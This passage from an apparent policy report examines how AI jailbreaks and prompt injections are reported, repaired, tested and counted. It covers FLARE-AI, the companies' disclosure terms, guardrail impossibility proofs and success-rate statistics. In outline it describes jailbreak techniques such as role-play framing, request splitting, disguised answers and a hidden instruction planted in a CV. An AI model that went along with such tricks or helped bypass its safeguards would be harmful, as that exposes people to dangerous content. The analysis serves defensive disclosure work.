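| Google, AI bug bounty | Its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, content form | Its own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, bug bounty | Its own systems | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
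| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any system | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

Longpre and colleagues found five recurring problems, one of which was low awareness of the reporting systems. Many AI researchers did not know about the OpenAI and Anthropic forms, and even more did not know they could report flaws to CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. This is a problem for those who favor using CERT/CC, because it cannot help with flaws that nobody reports to it.

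People who found a reporting form often could not tell whether it covered their problem. Google, for example, divides attacks that use prompts into four categories and accepts only three of them in its bug bounty. The organisations that receive reports also classify flaws and harms differently, so one cannot easily use another's reports.

The forms also leave out details that companies need. A developer who receives a complaint about Claude needs to know which version it concerns, whether an extended reasoning mode was on, and whether the person used the website, the API or another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name. Better forms would help developers identify which version of a hosted model a report concerns, but only if users can see which version they are using.

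Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI companies share flaw reports with competitors, although eight of the 12 organisations have a process for sharing reports with others. A person who finds a flaw in several models therefore has to tell each maker separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

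The remaining problem is how to report image models that can produce sexual images of children. Possessing such images can be a crime, so a researcher who attaches them as evidence may break the law. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on this.

Parts of the comparison are already out of date. Longpre and colleagues last checked the form for Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure program in July 2025, and Anthropic has since closed that program to new reports and directs people to its bug bounty. A directory of reporting channels needs regular updates, or it will send researchers to forms that no longer work.

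### Who helped design FLARE-AI

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Academics were the largest group, with 14 people, followed by nine people from AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Four came from bodies that coordinate vulnerability reports: two from CERT/CC, one from MITRE and one from CISA. CISA was the only national CERT involved, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that most participants came from North America and Europe.

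People who report flaws wanted a short form, but people who receive the reports wanted as much detail as possible. The designers settled on six required fields and up to 30 in total. Optional questions appear only when earlier answers make them relevant. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. Their complaints led to clearer terms and an "unknown" option for people who cannot tell which model they are using.

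### One report from start to finish

Suppose a researcher asks two companies' chatbots how to make a poison, presenting the request as a scene in a play. She tries this 200 times on each. The first chatbot explains how 12 times and the second 30 times.

On the FLARE-AI website, she first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual material about children. Her answers are no, yes and no, which makes hers a vulnerability report. If someone had already been poisoned, it would be a security incident. If she had answered yes to the question about children, the site would have directed her to the proper authorities, and she could not have submitted the report in the usual way.

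She then names both chatbots, with their versions if she can see them, and says whether she used a website or an API. She can leave out her contact details, but then the companies could not ask her questions. Next she chooses the kind of harm, here physical, and rates it separately for individuals and for society. The designers separated these ratings because some problems, such as flattery, look minor for one person but serious across millions.

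Because someone could misuse this flaw, she also gets questions about what an attacker would need. The form links to each company's rules so that she can say which ones the models' answers break. She describes the method, attaches examples and adds her figures of 12 and 30 successes in 200 attempts. CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak notes lacked such figures. They are optional in FLARE-AI, so many people will probably leave them out.

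Finally, she says whether she has published the jailbreak or plans to. People who handle reports told the designers that this was critical for deciding which to deal with first, but only two of the 12 systems, CERT/CC's and Google's, included this question. She can then download the report as a file that other organisations' software can read.

The form relies heavily on the reporter's judgment. Longpre and colleagues' sample report, about copying part of a commercial model, lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but its description field describes an attack that recovered parts of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The sample also lists real-world harm as having occurred, although the flaw was discovered through testing. An analyst could sort out these mistakes in a few minutes, but software that uses those fields to decide who receives a report would repeat them.

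### Where the report goes

The last page lists organisations, with the likely ones already selected. For the researcher's jailbreak, these might be the two chatbot makers, CERT/CC and a public database of AI flaws. She can add or remove organisations. The software can also convert her report into the formats that CERT/CC and the CVE program use, so FLARE-AI is partly a new way to submit reports to the existing system.

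Most of this routing does not work yet. When Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, they called it a demo and said it delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them. They did not say how many. The researcher would have to send the file herself to everyone else on her list.

CERT/CC is one of the organisations connected to FLARE-AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University, one of its engineers linked FLARE-AI to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to manage cases. Staff from CERT/CC and from the university's AI security incident response team review each report. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected companies, including any whose systems the researcher did not test.

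The two sides overlap, since Lauren McIlvenny, who argues for bringing AI flaws into existing coordination, also co-wrote FLARE-AI. They differ mainly on scope. CERT/CC coordinates security vulnerabilities, while FLARE-AI takes reports of any flaw, hazard or incident. A report on the biased hiring model would fit easily into FLARE-AI's form, but CERT/CC might have no reason to act on it, and the researcher would then depend on the model's maker or a public database.

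Longpre and colleagues do not yet have evidence that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and they list testing this as future work. Their survey gives good reasons to think reporting is difficult, but it cannot show whether easier reporting would change what companies do.

### What AI companies accept, and on what terms

The AI companies' own channels for jailbreak reports are just as uneven. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks only at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they show that the terms varied greatly even within one company in August 2026.

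| Channel | Who can use it | Secrecy | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction | Accepted applicants | Covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications | OpenAI grades the report by a rubric the researcher cannot see |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction | Accepted applicants | Covers jailbreaks even after a fix, unless Anthropic consents | Anthropic grades the report by a rubric the researcher cannot see |
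| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | No agreement to sign; publication after agreeing the timing | Review by Anthropic, without payment |
| Google, feedback buttons in its products | Any user | None mentioned | No acknowledgement for a "thumbs-down" |
| SpaceXAI, email address | Anyone | None mentioned | One automatic reply, in Barton-Cooper's case |

A lasting secrecy agreement is much stricter than coordinated disclosure, which usually delays publication by a few months. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a working jailbreak for chemical weapons could do great harm before the company blocks it. There is less reason to make a researcher get permission to mention a jailbreak that no longer works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

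The claim that people outside these programs have nowhere to report safely is slightly overstated. OpenAI has a public form for reporting harmful content, and Anthropic gives an email address for jailbreaks. But neither channel comes with a stated response time or rules on when a researcher may publish, and reports sent this way may not reach the staff who could fix the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to contact people they knew inside the companies.

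Companies may also stay silent for legal reasons. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a model's risks could help someone prove negligence in court, so acknowledging a report can put a company at legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer this only as a possible explanation, and a small or disorganised safety team could also explain the silence.

Anthropic opened its less secretive program after a public crisis. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, officials heard within days of Fable 5's release in June that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and take the model offline. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic later invited researchers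 to report such jailbreaks and published a draft scale for rating their severity.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the danger of the jailbreaks, explains why Anthropic is open about jailbreaks that help with hacking but secretive about those that help with chemical weapons. The timing supports this conclusion. Secrecy is easier to defend for chemical weapons, though, because a company can patch software that a jailbroken model helps someone attack, but there is no similar way to fix people's vulnerability to chemicals.

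An open reporting channel does not guarantee a lasting fix. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a short Greek summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, reported in December that a researcher had sent Anthropic two jailbreaks, which the company marked as resolved. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, he tried one of them again with the same wording, and it worked. He says the company did not answer his further reports. This is one person's account, and it does not give the number of attempts. If the jailbreak now works only once in 100 tries, it could be much weaker than before, but nobody outside Anthropic could tell that from the "resolved" label.

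### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask companies to use secrecy agreements that cover harmful details but let researchers share them with governments and other affected companies. The agreements would also let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. The two also want companies to publish their grading rules, keep reporting channels open all year, and regularly exchange jailbreaks with each other.

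In the longer term, they want their proposed clearing house to take over much of this work. It would take reports, grade them and alert companies and governments. It would also check who submits reports, ask outside specialists to judge whether a model's answer is really dangerous, and help companies share data for training their safeguard classifiers. It would pay and credit researchers, and publish how often jailbreaks occur, how serious they are and how long each company takes to fix them.

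The published figures could be the most useful part for customers, who currently cannot compare how quickly two companies respond. But "time to fix" would need a careful definition. If an attack's success rate falls from 6% to 1% in a week and stays there, one company might report a fix in seven days while another reports that the flaw is still open. The clearing house would have to repeat each test itself, or the company with the loosest definition would appear to be the fastest.

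Funding could also be a problem, because the companies would pay the researchers' rewards and the organisation that grades their models would depend partly on their support. An agreement that spread the cost over several years would make it harder for a company to withdraw after a bad grade.

This proposal is much narrower than the others, since it would do nothing about the biased hiring model. Some evaluators already think that different flaws need different treatment. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, which tests AI systems, follows the traditional approach of warning the developer in advance only for security vulnerabilities. It counts a small number of severe safeguard failures as security vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks that work on almost any request, and calls most other problems with a model's behaviour "behavioral flaws". This is sensible for urgent cases,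 but Transluce also requires that a security vulnerability have a specific, feasible technical fix, and many jailbreaks may not have one.

### Catalogues outside the CVE program

Anyone can report a flaw in any company's AI system to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), without waiting for the CVE program or a clearing house to create a public record. AVID sorts cases under security, ethics and performance, and the hiring model could have an entry under ethics. Longpre and colleagues found that AVID publishes what it receives but has no process for coordinating with the companies concerned, so an entry does not start work on a fix.

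GCVE, which the Luxembourg response team CIRCL supports, is a decentralised way of numbering vulnerabilities. Participating organisations assign identifiers and decide for themselves what qualifies for one. A national team or a research group could therefore number jailbreaks even if every AI company refused to. But many companies' security tools would miss these identifiers, as they miss CERT/CC's internal numbers.

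China has state-run databases for vulnerabilities in AI products, which shows that a government can set one up without waiting for international agreement. However, separate national databases may record the same flaw under different names.

### Whether another system would help

Critics can object that FLARE-AI adds a 13th place to report AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues reply that they designed it to connect the other 12, so that one report can go to many recipients in the formats they already use. This is a good answer if the recipients connect, but if most never do, researchers will have one more form to fill in and will still have to contact each company themselves.

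Making reports easy to send also creates work for the people who receive them. If 100 people find the same jailbreak and each sends it to 12 organisations, their staff will receive 1,200 messages about one problem. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that a flood of minor reports is one of the main difficulties for such schemes. Security researchers also warned FLARE-AI's designers about this, and suggested software that recognises near-duplicates worded differently. This could help, but two similar prompts may exploit different weaknesses, so someone would still have to check the matches.

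Chowdhury was also concerned that FLARE-AI lacks authority, since it is voluntary and companies can ignore the reports they receive. In June 2026 three members of the US Congress, Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer, introduced a bill that would require NIST to write standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database of them. Some of FLARE-AI's developers advised on the bill, and Ghosh and his colleagues believe a public database would encourage companies to fix problems. NIST would also have to maintain this database when it can no longer add details to every CVE record. Separately, the US government plans an AI cybersecurity clearing house, which could become another official place to send reports.

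Attackers could also use a collection of unfixed flaws. FLARE-AI does not store reports on a central server, and the reporter decides who receives each one. Its designers intend developers to get the full technical details and public databases to get only what is safe to publish. This avoids creating a single target, but every recipient still holds a copy, and a dozen organisations are harder to secure than one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would delay publication and check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks. A delay works best when a fix arrives before it ends. If a company can only make the jailbreak less reliable, the clearing house will have to decide how much to publish while the attack still sometimes works.

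## The view that model flaws must be contained because they cannot be fully fixed

The national cybersecurity agencies of Germany and Britain expect some prompt injection attacks to keep working after every repair, so they advise organisations to limit in advance what an attacker could do by taking control of a model. People who design reporting systems, by contrast, generally expect that a company can repair a flaw once it hears about it.

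### Instructions and data in one stream

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned on 18 July 2023 about prompt injection through outside material such as web pages and emails. Companies were then starting to connect chatbots to mailboxes and programming tools. In its title, BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023) calls the problem an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications. According to it-sa 365 (2023), a security trade website, BSI considered these attacks "fundamentally difficult to prevent" and knew of no reliable countermeasure that did not also "significantly limit functionality".

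The agency was responding to flaws that researchers had already tried to disclose in the usual way. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, says its researchers first published the flaws in February 2023 and also told vendors such as OpenAI and Microsoft. According to CISPA, the vendors could not yet fully fix the flaws because they were so complex.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained the cause in more detail in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, warns that comparing the two is dangerous. NVIDIA relies on a similar comparison when it places the fault in the application. But a language model, unlike a database, has no separate channel for commands. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, whoever wrote it.

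David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. In his CV, a candidate hides an instruction to approve him for interview. The developer meant the model to treat the CV as data, but nothing in the model enforces that.

Developers can make the trick less likely to work by training a model to prioritize its real instructions, marking outside text as data, or running a detector for suspicious text. David C sees all three as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. The marks are also text, and the model has learned to follow them most of the time, but not always.

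He therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker does not have. Programmers can usually fix this in ordinary software, but he sees "a good chance" that the risk will remain in language models. His reasoning applies to current models, and someone could still invent a type that keeps instructions separate from data.

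### Limiting what a model can do

The NCSC advises developers to first ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use, and then restrict those tools with ordinary code. For example, a rule that blocks email to unknown addresses will still work if a hidden instruction causes the model to try to send one.

David C recommends a principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something from another person, its privileges should drop to that person's. If an assistant opened a stranger's email in an office worker's inbox, it could then still summarise the email, but it could not search her other messages or forward them. An instruction hidden in the email might spoil the summary, but it could not expose her private mail.

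The assistant would also be less useful, which is the loss of function that BSI described. She might want it to read a customer's email, look up his order and reply, but a strict version of this rule would prevent that.

Monitoring can catch some of what the restrictions miss. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may be an early sign that one is under way. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase, and against trusting products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong choice for it. CERT-In recommends similar restrictions while a flaw has no patch, but the NCSC wants developers to build them in permanently.

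Mathematical results support controlling a program's actions instead of its text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that a monitor can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it sees every action before it happens and can stop it. No filter can always determine from a program's text alone whether the program will take one of those actions. The monitor's two conditions are hard to meet in practice, and someone also has to identify every action that should be forbidden.

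Restricting actions helps much less when the harm is in the answer itself. The recruiter's model needs no tools to give a bad candidate a high score, so a person would have to check its decisions. When a jailbreak produces instructions for making a poison, the company has to rely on filtering answers, watching accounts and deciding who may use the model. It can do none of this for a model that people download and run themselves. In July 2026, ENISA expected such models to match the frontier models of the time within a year.

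### What Vassilev proved about guardrails

The NCSC and BSI reason from how current models work, while Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, looked for a limit that would apply to any AI system. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which showed that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every true statement about whole numbers. Vassilev replaces the rules of mathematics with guardrails, the rules and filters that keep an AI system within its maker's policy.

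He assumes that attackers work through prompts and that the guardrails are a finite set of checks a computer can carry out. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. His first theorem covers an ideal system with unlimited computing power and no limit on prompt length. A second covers real systems, which can read only a limited amount of text but still accept far more prompts than anyone could test.

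The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a number.

1. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the guardrails could verify the statement for one of those prompts. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stop at the first verified case and output that prompt.
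3. The search program has to store n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed amount of other code. If n is large, the whole program is much shorter than n.
4. A program shorter than n has now output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the guardrails can never verify the statement.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any finite set of guardrails. The theorem behind this conclusion shows only that the guardrails cannot verify how short a program could produce a forbidden prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. The conclusion requires further assumptions, including that the system must still answer legitimate requests, since a filter that refused every prompt would let no attack through.

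Amer and colleagues describe this trade-off more exactly. If a model could output any text, a perfect filter would exist only if some algorithm could decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on programs that would do something harmful. Any filter that catches every harmful program must also block infinitely many harmless ones. But real models have a maximum output length, and so only finitely many possible outputs. A perfect filter for them exists in principle, although no general method can produce it.

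These results do not show how often attacks succeed. A filter could misclassify infinitely many texts that nobody ever writes. Amer and colleagues state that their theorem does not establish how likely or how expensive a successful attack is. Vassilev's proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, and he expects attacks to become harder as defenders add rules against newly discovered ones.

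In a June 2026 NIST announcement, Vassilev recommended constantly searching for new attacks, updating continuously and preparing to recover quickly. He wants a new attack to require more resources than attackers can spend. This aim is realistic even if perfect protection is impossible, so the proof does not justify giving up on repairs. Amer and colleagues consider it a moral failure to use the impossibility of perfection to avoid responsibility. They want policymakers to state a tolerated error rate for a given kind of use and attacker.

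### Reporting flaws that may come back

Reports are still useful if repairs only make attacks harder, because each report can add to the difficulty. The NCSC supported this idea in September 2025 together with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, considers how vulnerability disclosure could be adapted to "safeguard bypasses", which include jailbreaks. According to Professional Security, the two bodies suggested principles for bounty and disclosure programmes, based partly on AISI's experience judging a contest to attack AI agents.

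Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles. A company should define the scope clearly and deal with the weaknesses it already knows about before it invites reports. It should also make each report easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique ID.

The two organisations warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. They did not settle how public such programmes should be, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, or how a company should mitigate a bypass once it receives a report. Organisers of an ordinary disclosure programme usually do not have to work out how to mitigate a flaw, because they expect a patch.

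### How well repairs have held

Anthropic repaired Claude Fable 5 in less than three weeks in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. While the model was offline because of US export controls, Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier to recognise the technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to a less capable model.

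The new classifier used in the repair flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. The company had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it does not show how well the classifier would handle others. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It also argues that this jailbreak was minor, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

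An earlier series of tests at Anthropic is the best-documented case of attackers adapting to a repaired product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of a system that blocks answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid people to attack each version using eight test questions. The oldest version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past it by splitting up a request or getting the model to disguise its answer, so that each classifier received only part of the exchange.

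Anthropic's second version used a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. After 100 hours, one attacker still found a universal jailbreak, which worked on all eight questions. The third version used two classifiers in sequence to reduce costs. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it, but experts outside the programme later found several, with considerable effort and automated tools.

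The table shows how often attackers found a high-risk jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | User requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
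| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Latest version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The latest version withstood about 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. It had one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, which is too little data to show that it is the strongest of the four. At the oldest version's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer versions together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest version's rate. This is better evidence that the redesign helped, although Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

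A successful jailbreak can still be of limited use to an attacker, because it can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that disguised requests and answers. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other.

Government testers have often broken new safeguards quickly. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic's paper, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". AISI later developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

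According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's report, AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch. It developed some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. Its repairs to GPT-5.5 had not prevented new attacks on GPT-5.6, although it is unclear whether any of these were variants of the GPT-5.5 attack.

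The effort needed to bypass safeguards has still risen over a longer period. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) records a 40-fold difference in the effort attacks required for some kinds of malicious request. The time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). AISI could nevertheless bypass the safeguards of every system it tested.

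In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four models and estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every field tested, and that breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

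A cost difference of more than 200 to 1 is strong evidence that repairs matter. FAR.AI adds that defences already exist for every weakness it found, so the makers of the weaker models cannot blame a mathematical limit. But a criminal group can afford $14,000, and FAR.AI's figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6 in hours, probably in part because they were more skilled and tested versions that OpenAI had not finished repairing.

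Models are also getting better at resisting prompt injection, the flaw that the NCSC and BSI consider intrinsic. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), scores on known attacks through connected services rise from 0.65 for GPT-5.1 to a perfect 1.00 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test with stronger attacks through search and other tools, the score rises from 0.42 to 0.91. A perfect score on known attacks doesn't show how a model will respond to new ones. David C never denied that training could make attacks rarer, but a company whose assistant reads thousands of strangers' emails a day would still need to limit what the assistant can do.

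### What a clean test can show

A company that has repaired a jailbreak will usually test it again. If N independent attempts all fail, the jailbreak's success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N, at 95% confidence.

The table applies this formula to tests of different sizes. The last column shows the chance that an attacker with 200 independent tries would succeed at least once if the true rate were that high.

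| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still plausible | Attacker's chance in 200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 18% |
| 11,700 | 0.026% | 5% |

A test of 100 attempts with no successes therefore gives almost no information about how a persistent attacker would fare. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 200 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, a tester would need about 11,700 attempts without a success.

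The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's figure for Fable 5. If exactly 1% of attempts got past the new classifier at random, an attacker with 200 tries would have about an 87% chance of getting past it at least once. The real danger is probably lower. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help a cyberattacker.

Blocked attempts also reveal the attacker. If Anthropic closed an account after 20 attempts, the chance of success per account would be about 18%, and an attacker would need ten accounts to get back to 87%. Monitoring therefore works well alongside an imperfect filter if new accounts are hard to open.

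Rewording is harder to allow for. Suppose a tester tries 30 rewordings of a jailbreak 100 times each, and all 3,000 attempts fail. She has good evidence about those 30 wordings, but they are only 30 examples of how an attacker might rephrase the request. Even if she chose them at random from everything attackers might write, up to 9.5% of the other wordings could still work. Repeating the same prompts would not lower this figure, so she would need to test more wordings.

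### What a patch record would need to contain

For ordinary software, a record that a flaw was "fixed in version X" is normally enough. When a hosted model has no visible version and a repair may only make the flaw rarer, a useful record would describe both the repair and the test. The table shows how much of that information Anthropic has published for two of its repairs.

| Information | Fable 5 repair | Latest weapons classifiers |
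|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguard version | Fable 5 with a new classifier; no version number | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a described design |
| Test set | Amazon's technique; no list of prompts | Eight questions about weapons |
| Number of attempts | Not stated | About 198,000 |
| Result | Over 99% blocked | One high-risk jailbreak, none universal |
| Date | Announced 30 June 2026 | Published January 2026 |
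| Wrongly refused requests | More than before; no figure | No separate figure; 0.05% of all requests refused |
| Outside check | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards | Outside attackers took part; Anthropic ran the test |

The version of the safeguards matters as much as the version of the model. Antivirus companies number their lists of known malware separately from the program that uses them, and an AI company could do the same with its classifiers. A customer or a national CERT could then tell whether a test result applied to the service people were using on a given day. AISI's difficulty with GPT-5.5 shows that even a tester working with the developer may be unable to tell.

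A record also needs the rate of wrongly refused requests, because a company can bring any attack's success rate down to zero by refusing everything. The 0.05% refusal rate in the table includes correct refusals. On a service with ten million requests a day, it would mean 5,000 refusals a day. A company that halved an attack's success rate but refused ten times as many harmless questions might have made its product worse overall, and customers could not tell from the success rate alone.

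Every result would need a date and a plan for repeating the test, because a later model or classifier can bring an old flaw back. Software companies routinely rerun old tests after a change, a practice called regression testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company did this for GPT-6 Astra, using jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. If OpenAI published those jailbreaks' success rates by date, outsiders could see whether a repair had lasted. The label "resolved" doesn't show this, since Anthropic reportedly gave it to a jailbreak that later worked again.

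A company could not safely publish the prompts while some still worked. It could give them to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or to a government tester, who would rerun them and publish only the numbers. The coordinator would also have to decide whether a reworded jailbreak belonged in the existing record or needed a new one.

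## Whether a model flaw can be identified and counted

An identifier for a flaw is useful only if two people can tell whether they have found the same flaw. In conventional software, programmers can usually tell by comparing the code that fails. With jailbreaks, researchers outside the company that developed the model can compare only prompts and answers, and they may disagree about whether a reworded prompt reveals a new flaw.

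Matching reports of the same flaw takes work even for ordinary bugs. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Ken Williams of Broadcom said that organisations may find a flaw themselves and then receive a report of it from outsiders months later. Unless someone recognises the match, the organisation will investigate the flaw twice.

### How the CVE program counts flaws

CNAs count vulnerabilities mainly by whether a supplier could fix each one independently, as NIST explains. The CVE Program (2016) proposed this test to replace an older practice of counting by type of vulnerability. The CVE Program's current rules also cover less simple cases:

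- If a flaw arises only when two conditions occur together, they count as one flaw.
- If several products share the vulnerable code, they share one ID. If they don't, each should get its own.
- If products are vulnerable because they use another product's functions or specification, they share one ID when no secure way to use it exists. When there is a secure way, each vulnerable product gets its own.

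A CNA should assign one ID if it is unsure whether two issues are independently fixable, but separate IDs if it is unsure whether two products share code.

These rules suit ordinary software because an analyst can read the code and predict what a fix would change. Nobody can do that reliably with a model's weights, so a company usually has to make a repair and test it against two jailbreaks to learn whether it stops both.

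### One jailbreak, counted four ways

Suppose a researcher finds that chatbots will answer a forbidden question if she says she is translating an old textbook. She writes three versions of this request, and each works on four models. The number of flaws depends on two things she doesn't know:

| | One repair stops all three wordings | Each wording needs its own repair |
|---|---|---|
| **The four models share one cause** | 1 flaw: the technique | 3 flaws: one for each wording |
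| **Each model has its own cause** | 4 flaws: one for each model | 12 flaws: one for each pairing of wording and model |

Suppose a technique works on four models and has three wordings. If all four were versions of the same downloadable model, and its maker could stop the technique by retraining it once, it would make sense to count 1 flaw. If each retraining stopped only one wording, the count would be 3. If four companies had each trained their own model, the count would be 4 if each company could block the whole technique with a new safeguard classifier, and 12 if each had to deal with every wording separately.

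Real repairs would probably differ between companies. One company's classifier might block two of the wordings together, while another's blocks all three. If each model has its own cause, any total from 4 to 12 is possible.

A CNA that applied the rules before anyone had attempted a repair would probably assign 4 IDs. It could not tell whether the wordings could be fixed independently, so it would group them, and it would separate the models because they don't share code. This is reasonable, since each company would be responsible for one record. But someone could argue for a single ID on the grounds that nobody knows a secure way to train a language model, much as CERT/CC's staff once considered one for gradient descent.

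The count may also change after a repair. If one company retrains its model and the third wording still works, its CNA may treat the remaining problem as a new vulnerability or keep it under the old ID. CNAs may also merge or split records later. Such changes are manageable for the occasional software bug with an incomplete fix, but CNAs could have to revise a jailbreak's records after every repair.

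Responsibility for assigning IDs is also divided. Each company can assign them only within its own scope, so Anthropic could not number a flaw in Google's model. If the four companies' scopes overlapped and they disagreed about who should assign an ID, the lowest-level body they share in the program would decide. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could cover all four companies, but its record would still have to list at least one affected product, so the CVE program cannot assign an ID to a technique alone.

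A CVE record should contain enough information to distinguish the flaw from similar ones. For a jailbreak, the most useful information is the prompt, which nobody should publish while it still works. A company could instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the text, so that anyone who had the same prompt could confirm the match. But changing a single comma would produce a different hash, so it would identify only exact copies.

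### When a reviewer sees nothing

Two people who use the exact same prompt may get different results. If a jailbreak succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, a reviewer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing the flaw.

| True success rate | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
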